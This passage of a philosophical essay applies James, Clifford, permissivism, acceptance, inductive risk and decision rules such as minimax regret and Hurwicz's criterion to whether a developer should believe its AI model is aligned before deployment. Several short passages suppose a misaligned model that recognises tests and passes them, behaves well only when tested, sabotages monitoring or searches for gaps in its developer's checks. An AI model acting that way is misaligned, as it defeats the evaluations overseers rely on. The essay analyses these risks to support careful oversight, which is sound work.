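Releasing a powerful model widely may be irreversible, so the option can be momentous. People usually want more evidence before an irreversible decision, but on James's account irreversibility helps to justify belief without it. This is easier to accept in his own examples, where the believer bears the risk. He defended a right to believe "at our own risk", and to choose his own form of risk when his stake was important enough. A developer who wrongly believes that its model is aligned endangers other people, as the shipowner did, and James's argument does not establish a right to do that.

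The developer's option also does not seem to be forced. James's example of an unforced option was the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one, which a person can avoid by staying at home. A developer has to choose some act, since holding back is an act too, but it can do so without believing either hypothesis outright. For example, it can hold a credence of 0.8 in one of them and restrict deployment.

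James denied that religious doubters could escape the choice by waiting. He compared them to a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he is not sure she would be an angel as a wife. The man loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. Waiting forfeits the benefit, which comes only to those who commit themselves. By contrast, if the developer's model is aligned, restricted deployment gains 60 whether or not anyone at the company believes that it is aligned.

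In a note to the essay, James says that the whole defence of religious faith depends on action, and that faith would be superfluous if it made no difference to conduct. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use his argument to justify believing in alignment. If the belief does not change the developer's choice, it is superfluous by James's test. If it moves a developer with a credence of 0.8 in alignment from restricted to full deployment, the expected utility falls from 40 to −100.

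James himself recommended suspending judgement on most scientific questions, where we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". Whether a finished model is aligned is a question of this sort. He took a different view of facts that people help to bring about.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James's best-known example comes from another essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality". *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reproduces the passage. A climber in the Alps has got himself into a position he can escape only by a terrible leap, and he has never made one like it. If he is confident, he keeps his nerve and lands safely. If he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to rely on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

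Suppose the climber has a 0.8 chance of landing safely if he is confident, with a credence of 0.8 in success, and a 0.3 chance if he is doubtful, with a credence of 0.3. Either credence would be accurate once he held it, so the evidence does not tell him which to adopt. But he has an excellent practical reason to prefer 0.8, because he is more likely to land safely if he is confident.

Evidentialists have a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) illustrates with a patient whose confidence improves his chance of surviving cancer. If he knows this, his knowledge may count as evidence that he will survive, and his belief may not break Clifford's rule. Even so, the confident climber has evidence only for a credence of 0.8, and would be overconfident if he felt certain. The reply also does not explain why he should become confident, and on that point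 James seems to be right.

*The Will To Believe* extends the idea to groups. A few robbers can rob a train full of brave passengers because the robbers can rely on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If each passenger believed that all the others would resist with him, he would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

The tractability of alignment is partly like this, because it depends on effort, and people are more likely to try if they think they can succeed. Optimism may attract researchers and money, and may help companies cooperate on safety work that none would do alone. If everyone thought the problem hopeless, few people would work on it and it might well go unsolved.

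But optimism can also reduce effort. A company that thinks alignment is nearly solved may spend less on it. James's argument supports only the belief that hard work could solve it, which may lead a company to spend more. Effort does not always require a belief in success, however. If a research programme would raise the chance of solving a problem from 0.2 to 0.5, and a solution is worth 100, the programme is worth 30 on average. A team that could run it for less than 30 should do so, even though failure would remain as likely as success. The climber needed confidence because doubt made him jump badly. Researchers can do good work while doubting that they will succeed, though probably few could continue for years on a problem they thought hopeless.

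The argument fails for a finished model, because believing it is aligned does not change it. A developer's attitude might affect a model still in training, for instance if text expressing trust or suspicion entered the training data. But the effect would then come from the text, which the developer could write without believing it.

Confidence made the climber safer, but a false belief in alignment can make deployment more dangerous by weakening monitoring. In the running example, restricted deployment of a misaligned model has a utility of −40. Suppose the loss is that small only because staff watch the model and stop it when it misbehaves, and that the utility would be −400 if they became confident and stopped watching. At a credence of 0.8, the expected utility of restricted deployment would then fall from 40 to 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 400 = −32, and the developer would do better to hold the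 model back.

### Can two developers disagree and both be rational?

Two developers may reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether both can be rational. *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* (Jackson and LaFore, 2024) defines permissivism as the view that some bodies of evidence permit more than one rational attitude towards a claim. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that there is never more than one. The attitudes may be credences, or belief, disbelief and suspended judgement.

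Some permissivists claim only that different people can rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways. Others make the stronger claim that a single person can have more than one rational response. Jackson (2026) defends the stronger claim in *The Case for Epistemic Options* and thinks that such cases are fairly common, though she acknowledges that most philosophers reject the claim.

Roger White is the best-known critic of permissivism. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) summarises the principle he relies on: if some evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis, it makes it rational for everyone. White's main target is the view that someone could rationally believe either a claim or its denial on the same evidence. He argues that something arbitrary and unconnected with the truth would then have to determine which one she believed. She could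 also switch between the two beliefs whenever she liked, and each time she would consider her new belief true.

Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield defend permissivism by denying that evidence supports a conclusion by itself. Kelly draws on James's two aims. Someone who cares more about finding truths may reasonably believe on weaker evidence than someone who cares more about avoiding errors. Schoenfield appeals more generally to a person's epistemic standards, or ways of assessing evidence. Jackson and LaFore explain how this answers the point about switching. The evidence alone may leave two attitudes open, but adding a person's standards leaves only one, and she cannot switch at will because those standards stay the same.

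Permissivists point to disagreements in science. Palaeontologists who study the spikes and plates of *Stegosaurus* share their evidence, but some think they controlled body temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise one another. It seems harsh to call all but one group irrational. Still, White can ask why a person should have one set of standards rather than another. If a developer's standards favour optimism because optimists founded the company, its belief is stable, but the source of that belief is no more connected with the truth than White's arbitrary factor. Permissivism is more plausible when people can give some reason for their standards.

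A simple calculation makes Kelly's idea easier to assess. Let believing a truth be worth 1, believing a falsehood −w, and suspending judgement 0. For a person with credence p, believing is then worth p − w(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is greater than w/(1 + w). If w is 3, she should believe at credences above 0.75, and if w is 9, only above 0.9. (Richard Pettigrew has developed a formal version of James's argument that does not start from probabilities.) Two developers with the same credence of 0.8 that a model is aligned could therefore respond differently, one believing it and the other suspending judgement. This difference is harmless if they choose by expected utility, because they have the same credence and will both restrict deployment.

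A difference in credence is more serious. The two developers described earlier stayed at 0.5 and 0.97 however many tests the model passed. Jackson and LaFore note that standard Bayesian theory allows different starting credences. They also mention mathematical results showing that, under certain assumptions, people who start with different credences eventually agree if they share enough observations. Those results don't help here, because the shared observations are equally likely under both hypotheses.

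If uniqueness is true, at least one of the two developers is irrational, but uniqueness gives no way to tell which or to find the right credence. If permissivism is true, both may be rational, so neither can assume that the other has reasoned badly. The developer with a credence of 0.97 would still deploy fully, with an expected utility of 70 by its own estimate and −400 by the other's. Even if its credence is rational, it does not follow that other people should have to bear that risk.

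The disagreement may itself be a reason for the developers to reconsider. Philosophers dispute whether a person should become less confident when an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees. David Christensen thinks they should, but Kelly has argued that disagreement alone does not always require it. Some philosophers think disagreement can require people to revise their beliefs even if permissivism is true.

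In the running example, a very small revision would make restricted deployment the better choice. If the developer whose credence is 0.97 gave 4% weight to its rival's opinion and 96% to its own, its credence would fall to about 0.951, which is low enough. A developer who favours full release therefore has to be confident both in its own judgement and that a competent critic's judgement deserves almost no weight.

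Real developers also seldom share all their evidence, since each knows things about its own models that outsiders do not. Many of their disagreements may be unrelated to permissivism. Leike and Hubinger, who work at the same company and still disagree, are closer to the case philosophers discuss, in which people with the same evidence disagree. Schoenfield's *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* suggests that on some views the dispute between permissivists and their opponents is close to merely verbal. Even on those views, developers who disagree about whether to release a model have a substantive disagreement, whichever of them we call rational.

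### Practical reasons for belief

Practical considerations might also directly affect what a person should believe, even when holding the belief does not help make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who smells something like cannabis in the house. Her teenage son says it is incense. Believing he is lying would damage their relationship, so she has a practical reason not to believe it, even though her evidence suggests he is.

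Susanna Rinard defends a strong version of this view in papers such as *No Exception for Belief* (2017). She argues that the standards for rational belief are the same as those for anything else a person might do or be. The consequences of a belief therefore matter to whether one should hold it, just as the consequences of exercising matter to whether one should exercise. On this view, evidence is usually important because true beliefs are usually useful.

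Many evidentialists answer that belief by its nature aims at truth, so an attitude that someone adopts for its benefits is at best a defective belief. They can also distinguish reasons to believe something from reasons to cause oneself to believe it. If somebody offers the parent money for trusting her son, the offer gives her a reason to get herself to trust him, but not a reason to believe his story, because it doesn't make the story any more likely to be true.

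Another objection is that people cannot believe things at will. James agreed that nobody can decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln never existed. Jackson and LaFore observe that no sum of money would make a person believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but they point out that the evidence in these examples is decisive. It is less clear that people have no control over their beliefs when the evidence leaves a question open, as it may when a developer asks whether a system is aligned.

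If Rinard is right, a developer deciding whether to believe that its model is aligned would have to count all the consequences of the belief. The benefits might include higher morale, easier recruitment and a faster release, while the harms include weaker monitoring and danger to everyone the model could hurt. These harms fall in the cases where the belief is false, which have by far the largest payoffs in the running example. The developer can also get most of the benefits in other ways. A team that needs a premise for planning can accept one without believing it, and a company can raise morale by treating its staff well. Evidentialists would reject this reasoning, but they would agree that the developer should not believe its model is aligned for the sake of these benefits.

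### Do high stakes raise the standard for knowledge?

Evidentialists can also let practical matters affect how much evidence is enough. The encyclopedia notes that a moderate evidentialist can require little evidence for the belief that there is milk in the fridge, but much more for a pilot's belief that a building in a residential area is a legitimate target. Some philosophers go further and think the stakes help determine what a person knows.

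Jason Stanley made this argument in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with two cases about a bank. Hannah is driving to her bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit her pay and sees long queues. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier, so she plans to come back the next day. If little depends on when she deposits the money, we would probably agree that she knows the bank will be open. If she must deposit it before Monday to cover an important bill, it seems that she does not know and ought to check, although she has the same memory in both cases. Stanley concludes that her practical situation affects whether she knows.

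Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view from the principle that, roughly, a person who knows something can rationally act on it. So someone who cannot rationally act as though a claim were true does not know it.

In the running example, acting as though the model were aligned means deploying it fully. For a developer with a credence of 0.8, full deployment has an expected utility of −100, against 40 for restricted deployment. By the principle, the developer therefore does not know that the model is aligned, even if it is. If the worst outcome were −90 instead of −900, the expected utility of full deployment would be 62, and the stakes would no longer prevent the developer from knowing. The developer's evidence might still be too weak for other reasons.

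Critics think that this confuses knowing something with being in a position to act on it. They say Hannah may know that the bank will be open and should check anyway, because a mistake would have such serious consequences. The running example gives them some support. At a credence of 0.93, a developer who could only deploy fully or hold back should deploy fully, and under the principle it could know that the model is aligned. If somebody then worked out how to restrict deployment, and this was better than deploying fully, the developer would lose that knowledge without having learned anything new about the model. Defenders can reply that knowing something means being entitled to stop asking about it when deciding what to do, and that a safer option gives the developer a reason to start asking again.

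The dispute also overlaps with the debate about permissivism, since the stakes could help determine, along with the evidence, which attitude is rational for a person. Wu (2023) discusses the two debates together in *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism*.

Anyone who applies the principle to a developer must also decide whose stakes count. Clifford's shipowner had insurance, so a wreck would have cost him little. If only his own interests raised the standard, he would have needed less evidence than his passengers to know that the ship was safe. A developer whose investors or insurers would absorb its losses is in a similar position. The principle is a useful guide for such a developer only if the stakes include harm to other people.

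## How does acting on an assumption differ from believing it?

A person can believe a claim without being willing to rely on it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but refuse to rely on it until she has checked, because a fall would hurt her badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to separate belief from acceptance, which is a decision to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled. Conversely, a developer may plan on the assumption that its model is aligned while doubting that it is.

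### Belief and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen (1992) treats belief as a disposition that people cannot simply choose to have, and acceptance as something they do choose. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors believe or what they accept. If it declares what they accept, a juror who privately thinks the defendant guilty can honestly vote to acquit because the prosecution has not proved its case.

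According to Cohen, a person who accepts some premises also accepts whatever follows from them. This makes it dangerous to accept an assumption for every purpose. A company that accepts "the model is aligned" in this way must also accept that the model will not sabotage monitoring, and therefore that the model hardly needs to be monitored.

Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, so an assumption can be limited to a particular task. An engineer can assume that a system is aligned when she designs the product in the morning, and that it is misaligned when she designs its safeguards in the afternoon. She does not contradict herself, because she is not stating a belief in either case. Her credence that the system is aligned may stay at 0.9 all day. She would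 be making a mistake only if she used both assumptions in the same piece of reasoning.

The distinction may also settle part of the dispute between Clifford and James. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, proposes that when people seem to have practical reasons to believe something, those are reasons to accept it. The mother who smells something like cannabis could accept her son's story when deciding how to treat him, while keeping whatever credence the smell supports. A developer could likewise have good reasons to plan on a system being aligned without any reason to be more confident that it is. But an act is no safer when it rests on acceptance instead of belief, and the passengers of Clifford's shipowner would still have drowned if he had only accepted that his ship was sound.

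Acceptance is central to Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he thought that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that what it says about observable things is true (that it is "empirically adequate"). She also commits herself to working within the theory. She can use a theory of electrons every day and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

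This attitude still requires too much belief for a developer's purposes. Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet, so it would cover a misaligned model's conduct after release. Gideon Rosen pointed out that present evidence does not favour the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena, past and future, over the hypothesis that it fits those observed so far. A developer with good test results is in the same position. If it accepted alignment in van Fraassen's sense, it would believe that the model will keep behaving well, which is the belief in doubt. It needs an attitude that requires less belief, closer to Bratman's.

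The difference between accepting an assumption and believing it appears when the purpose changes. An engineer who accepts, only for product design, that a model is aligned will still want a way to shut it down. If she no longer sees the point of one, she probably now believes the model is aligned. Some philosophers doubt that acceptance and belief really differ, because a person who only accepts a theory may plan, build and experiment exactly as a believer would while the purpose stays the same.

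### What a working assumption costs

A developer who acts on an assumption can lose expected utility. The loss is the expected utility of the best act minus that of the act that would be best if the assumption were true. In the running example, full deployment is best if the system is aligned, and holding back is best if it is misaligned. At a credence of 0.9 in alignment, restricted deployment is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50 and full deployment is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so a developer who assumes alignment loses 50. At a credence of 0.97, full deployment is the best act, so the developer loses nothing by assuming alignment.

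| Credence in alignment | Best act | Cost of assuming alignment | Cost of assuming misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Hold back | 600 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Restrict | 410 | 10 |
| 0.80 | Restrict | 140 | 40 |
| 0.90 | Restrict | 50 | 50 |
| 0.97 | Deploy fully | 0 | 70 |

Wherever restricted deployment is the best act, both assumptions cost something.

A developer that knew its credence and had plenty of time could skip the assumption and compare expected utilities directly. But a company makes thousands of smaller decisions, and its staff cannot weigh both hypotheses every time. The test shows which decisions they can safely base on a premise. It often works even without an exact credence. For any credence from 0.5 to 0.9, assuming alignment in the release decision lowers expected utility by 50 to 410, so a developer in that range should not make that assumption.

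How much a developer loses by acting on an assumption instead of its credence depends on the decision as well as the credence. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.9 that its model is aligned and has already chosen restricted deployment. Its product team can write guides for a wider release at a cost of 3, and the guides will bring in 10 if the model is aligned and nothing if it is not. Writing them is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 on average. The team would write them if it assumed alignment, so it would lose nothing by that assumption, but if it assumed misalignment it would not write them and would forgo the average gain of 6.

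The developer's safety team has to decide whether to keep staff watching the model. Dropping them would raise the payoff from 60 to 62 if the model is aligned, but lower it from −40 to −400 if it is misaligned. With a 0.9 probability of alignment, restricted deployment has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 62 − 0.1 × 400 = 15.8 without the staff, compared with 50 with them. Assuming alignment would lead the team to drop the staff and lower the expected payoff by 34.2, while assuming misalignment would lead it to keep them, which is the better choice. The two teams should therefore work from opposite assumptions, even though both put the probability of alignment at 0.9.

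### Inductive risk

These calculations use utilities, so they depend on judgements about how good or bad the outcomes would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

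The running example illustrates Rudner's point. If a developer could only deploy fully or hold back, it would lose 900 if it wrongly accepted that the system is aligned and 100 if it wrongly rejected this. It should therefore accept the hypothesis only if its credence in alignment is above 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. If the worst outcome were −90, the threshold would drop to 90/190, or about 0.47, and the developer would need much less evidence to accept the same hypothesis.

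Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can combine the probabilities with the stakes. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. For example, the product team and the safety team above can use the same credence, even though one accepted premise would not serve them both.

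Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts that the hypothesis has that probability. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to how scientists produce their evidence, using research on whether dioxins harm laboratory animals. A researcher who sets the standard of statistical significance is trading false alarms, which lead to too much regulation, against missed effects, which lead to too little. A pathologist looking at a borderline slide of a rat's liver has to classify it before anyone can calculate a probability.

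People who test AI models make similar choices when they decide what counts as misbehaviour and how sensitive an automated monitor should be. When GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets that it may have suspected were fake, the UK AI Security Institute had to consider how much those attacks showed. Testers can still follow Jeffrey's advice despite some of these choices, because they can publish the borderline cases and show how the results change under different classifications. A greater difficulty is that his advice requires them to report a probability, and test results that fit both hypotheses equally well cannot supply one.

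### Choosing without accepting a theory

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) proposes a way to make decisions without accepting a theory or assigning probabilities. He recommends that researchers list every theory consistent with the data and with well-supported assumptions. Decision makers then compare how each act would turn out under every theory on the list. Manski writes that philosophers of science have not recognised that a decision maker need not accept one theory and reject the rest. This overlooks Jeffrey, who made much the same point seventy years earlier. Unlike Jeffrey's approach, which requires probabilities, Manski's can be used when no one has probabilities worth defending.

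The method comes from a branch of statistics that economists call partial identification. More data of the same kind reduce sampling error, but an identification problem would remain even with unlimited data. Missing data are the simplest example. Suppose that a developer's tests represent 80% of the situations in which people will use a model, and that the model misbehaves in 0.1% of that 80%. Nobody has observed it in the other 20%, where it might always misbehave or never do so. Its overall rate of misbehaviour therefore lies between 0.08% and 20.08%. This range is as wide as the share of unobserved situations, so repeating the same tests does not narrow it.

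Researchers often get a single figure by assuming that the data are missing at random. Here, that means assuming the model behaves the same way in untested situations as in tested ones, which would make the overall rate 0.1%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is particularly weak for a model that can recognise tests.

Weaker assumptions can still help. If the developer could show that misbehaviour is at most 10 percentage points more common in the untested situations, the overall rate could be no higher than about 2.1%. Combining sources may narrow a range further. In an example from Manski, data from three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the patients all have the same chance, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer could combine the findings of several audits in this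 way if it had good reason to think they measured the same thing. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a stronger assumption gives a sharper conclusion but less reason to trust it.

He criticizes the common advice to pick the simplest theory that fits. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and says philosophers have not examined whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. If he is right, a developer should not dismiss the possibility that a system complies only during tests just because a simpler explanation fits.

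To choose an act, Manski favours minimax regret, a rule that minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best act. He argues that regret is a good measure of inductive risk because it multiplies the chance of an error by the loss it causes. Conventional hypothesis tests allow about a 5% chance of one kind of error and 10–20% of the other, whatever is at stake. Suppose a developer deploys a model fully if it passes a test and holds back if it fails. An aligned model has a 95% chance of passing, and a misaligned one has a 10% chance, so both error rates are within the conventional limits. If holding back an aligned model loses 100 and deploying a misaligned one loses 900, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 if the model is aligned and 0.1 × 900 = 90 if it is misaligned. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes as often as an aligned one would, the second figure rises to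 855.

Manski also recommends that a health planner who does not know which of two treatments is better should sometimes give each to part of the population, so that a mistake affects fewer people. Restricted deployment of an AI model limits harm in the same way only if the harm grows with the number of users. A single copy of a misaligned model with access to a critical computer system might do most of the damage that a full release would.

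Manski acknowledges that his method covers only possibilities someone has thought of, and that it can show a choice is reasonable but not that it is optimal. For a developer, the hardest part may be deciding which hypotheses to consider. If the developer includes every hypothesis that fits the test results, some will predict catastrophe from any release, and a rule based on worst outcomes will always forbid release. If it leaves those hypotheses out, it has rejected them, and it faces Rudner's question of how much evidence is needed to do so.

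### Assuming the worst

Alignment researchers often work from a single premise, and a popular one is that things will go as badly as they can. Some reasons for adopting it are reasons to believe that things will go badly, and others are reasons to plan for that possibility even if it is unlikely.

A developer has reason to believe the worst case will happen if an adversary is looking for it. If a misaligned AI system is searching for gaps in its developer's checks, closing nine out of ten achieves little, because the system will use the tenth. For the same reason, it isn't reassuring that only a few of the system's possible actions would be disastrous. Training, however, has no aim of producing a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce. The mere possibility of one that could pass every check is very weak evidence of danger,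 so people who treat training as an adversary overestimate the risk.

Small risks can also add up. A developer may be right to call each of a hundred possible failures far-fetched, but if the failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 39%.

Cryptographers assume the worst without believing it. They design codes as though an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Some alignment researchers similarly assume that they will have no tools for looking inside a model, so that their method will not depend on them. Assuming the worst is convenient as long as the harder problem it creates has a solution. In machine learning that problem sometimes has none, and a researcher may then spend years on it when solving an easier version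 would have been enough.

Researchers may also focus on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there. In a common model, a given amount of progress on alignment adds a fixed amount to the log odds of success. Research that raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5% would raise it from 1% to only about 1.1%, or from 99% to only about 99.1%. Someone who thinks success is likely should therefore work on problems that would arise if things were worse than she expects, while someone who thinks failure is likely should plan for a world that is better than she expects. Both have to allow for what other people are already working on.

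In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) argues that when researchers must assume something they cannot check, they should choose the assumption least likely to make a bad approach to alignment look good. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to bring either enormous benefits or catastrophe, with little in between. Rejecting an approach that would have worked delays the benefits, while adopting one that fails could be disastrous, so he concludes that researchers should prefer the first mistake, other things being equal.

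Worley applies the policy to whether moral facts exist, and recommends keeping the question open. If there are no moral facts, an AI system designed to discover them could go badly wrong by mistaking some arbitrary principle for one and overriding what people want. A system that kept the question open could follow people's shared preferences and correct itself if it learned more.

Worley's other example is whether an AGI would have a mind. Methods that work on a system's algorithms and behaviour do not require it to have one, but methods that try to reason with it do. Assuming it has no mind is therefore safer, yet Worley recommends assuming it has one. He thinks methods based on algorithms and behaviour will almost certainly fail, because developers who keep selecting for a measure of alignment will get systems that score well without being aligned.

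The exception is sensible in principle, since a policy of rejecting doubtful approaches is of little use if it leaves none that could work. His reason for it is weaker, because developers who reasoned with an AI system would also have to judge the results by some measure, so the same problem would arise. And the improvements that Leike reports in current models came from the kind of training that Worley expected to fail, though nobody knows whether that training will work on much more capable systems.

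### Planning for the worlds where success is possible

People who think failure is likely have a different problem, which is how to plan at all. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity was very likely doomed and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival however low they were. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim but finds the slogan demoralising. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is losing badly can ask which cards, called her outs, would still let her win. She then plays as though she will draw one, because playing carefully to limit her losses would still lose the game.

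Ladish says people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, for instance by searching for new approaches or finding talented researchers. He does not recommend betting everything on one clever scheme. Readers objected that a card player can work out her outs but nobody can do this for AI, so a person who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she has not noticed. One reader added that a hundred people following the advice separately might work at cross purposes.

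Yudkowsky himself worried about what such reasoning does to people's judgement. A reader of Ladish's post describes the danger as repeatedly assuming whatever would make one's plans work, until one is living in a fantasy world. The reader recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. Simple arithmetic supports this warning, since five independent assumptions that each have a probability of 0.5 will all hold only about 3% of the time. A planner may never multiply the probabilities, because each assumption sounds modest on its own.

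Ladish answers that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so a person can reasonably work on one of them and assume others will manage the rest. He distinguishes this from assuming something because it is comfortable. The distinction is useful. If every route to success needs a certain breakthrough, people whose work would be pointless without it lose nothing by assuming it. But if only their favourite plan needs it, assuming it may stop them from noticing a better one.

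Drexler makes a bolder version of this argument in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*. He thinks that spectators estimate the odds of success, while participants ask what success would require and work backwards from there. He starts with the requirement of superintelligence that people can steer, because he thinks nothing else will matter without it. Anyone planning for a future that matters can then assume the help of very capable AI. For example, reliable computer security may require mathematical proofs that software contains no faults, on a scale only advanced AI could provide. Drexler doesn't consider it optimism to assume this help, because that AI is available in the futures he plans for.

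Drexler starts from one assumption and derives the rest from it, which avoids the series of separate hopeful assumptions that worried Yudkowsky. But participants still need to know the odds before choosing between options, for example if one would work in 30% of the futures with steerable superintelligence and another in 3%. His starting assumption is also open to doubt. A future in which governments delayed or prevented superintelligence would matter a great deal to the people living in it, and someone who plans only for steerable superintelligence has no reason to work towards it.

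### When a planner can ignore the other worlds

A small calculation shows when it is safe to plan only for worlds in which alignment is solvable. Let s be the probability that it is. The expected utility of an act is then:

s × (its utility if alignment is solvable) + (1 − s) × (its utility if alignment is not solvable)

If every available act has the same utility when alignment is unsolvable, the second term cannot affect which act is best. A planner can ignore it for any s above zero, however small. Suppose two research programmes have utilities of 50 and 30 if alignment is solvable, and both have a utility of −900 if it is not. With s at 0.1, their expected utilities are −805 and −807. The first programme has the higher expected utility at every value of s above zero.

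A release decision fails this condition. Suppose the developer's model is aligned if and only if the problem is solvable, so the payoffs are those of the running example. A developer that plans only for the solvable world compares payoffs of 100 for full deployment, 60 for restricted deployment and 0 for holding back, and deploys fully. But with s at 0.1, the expected utilities are −800, −30 and 0 respectively. People who argue that "we are doomed anyway if alignment is too hard" leave out the option of not releasing the model.

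Research can also fail the condition, because a safety project may make AI systems more capable. A desperate scheme to slow a competitor may destroy the trust needed for an agreement. At s = 0.1, the unsolvable world is nine times as likely as the solvable one, so a project meets the condition only if the harm it does in the unsolvable world is less than a ninth of the good it does in the solvable one. One of Ladish's critics made the related point that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem.

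A developer should also check how much it would lose by acting on a pessimistic assumption that turns out to be wrong. If it plans as though the model were misaligned and the model turns out to be aligned, keeping the monitoring staff means a loss of only 2, while holding the model back means a loss of 100. The developer should therefore want a better reason than general caution before holding the model back.

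## What do Hurwicz's criterion and its rivals recommend?

A developer who cannot defend any particular credence can still compare the possible outcomes of its acts. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, almost everyone who studies such decisions agrees that the chooser should first discard any act that is worse than some alternative in at least one state and better than it in none. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining acts, but no single best one. In the running example, the first step removes none of the three acts, because in any pair one does better if the model is aligned and the other does better if it is misaligned.

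### Five rules for choosing without probabilities

Maximin is the most cautious of the usual rules. The chooser picks the act whose worst outcome is best. Abraham Wald used it in his theory of statistical decisions. In the running example the worst outcomes are −900 for full deployment, −40 for restricted deployment and 0 for holding back, so a developer who follows maximin holds back.

Maximin makes sense against an opponent who wants the chooser to lose. Luce and Raiffa (1957), whose textbook *Games and Decisions* compares the main rules, point out that nature is not such an opponent. A misaligned model might become an opponent once it is running, but nobody makes it misaligned in response to the developer's choice. Maximin can also give up a large possible gain to make the worst outcome slightly better. In one of Luce and Raiffa's examples, one act pays 0 in one state and 100 in the other,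 while a safe act pays 1 in both. Maximin selects the safe act, and would still select it if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint with a bet on a bag of unknown contents. The bettor loses a penny if the bag holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials written on it in green ink, and otherwise wins a million pounds. Under maximin, he should refuse the bet.

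Under maximax, the opposite rule, a developer chooses the act with the highest best-case outcome. The best outcomes are 100, 60 and 0, so the developer deploys fully, and would do so even if the loss from a misaligned model were a thousand times larger.

Another rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all the states as equally probable and then maximises expected utility. Jacob Bernoulli had earlier formulated the principle behind it, that possibilities are equally likely if one has no reason to favour any of them. In the running example, the rule gives alignment a probability of 0.5 and so recommends restricting deployment.

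In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, the rule Manski favours, as an improvement on maximin. It picks the act whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best payoff in each case, is smallest. If the model is aligned, the best payoff is 100, and the regrets are 0 for full deployment, 40 for restricted deployment and 100 for holding back. If it is misaligned, the best payoff is 0, and the regrets are 900, 40 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 900, 40 and 100, so the rule picks restricted deployment. In Luce and Raiffa's example, the largest regret is 99 for the safe act and 1 for its rival, so minimax regret picks the rival and avoids the choice that made maximin look foolish.

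Also in 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and maximax. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts, he was interested in situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. His criterion gives each act a score:

score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The optimism weight, α, is the weight on the best outcome and lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the criterion is maximin, and at 1 it is maximax. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) also puts α on the best outcome, but Luce and Raiffa put it on the worst, so a weight of 1/4 in their book is 3/4 here.

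In the running example, full deployment scores 100α − 900(1 − α) = 1000α − 900, restricted deployment scores 100α − 40, and holding back scores 0. A developer who follows the criterion therefore holds back if α is below 0.4, restricts deployment between 0.4 and about 0.956, and deploys fully above that.

| Rule and what it compares | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Holding back | Verdict |
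|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst outcome | −900 | −40 | 0 | Hold back |
| Maximax: best outcome | 100 | 60 | 0 | Deploy fully |
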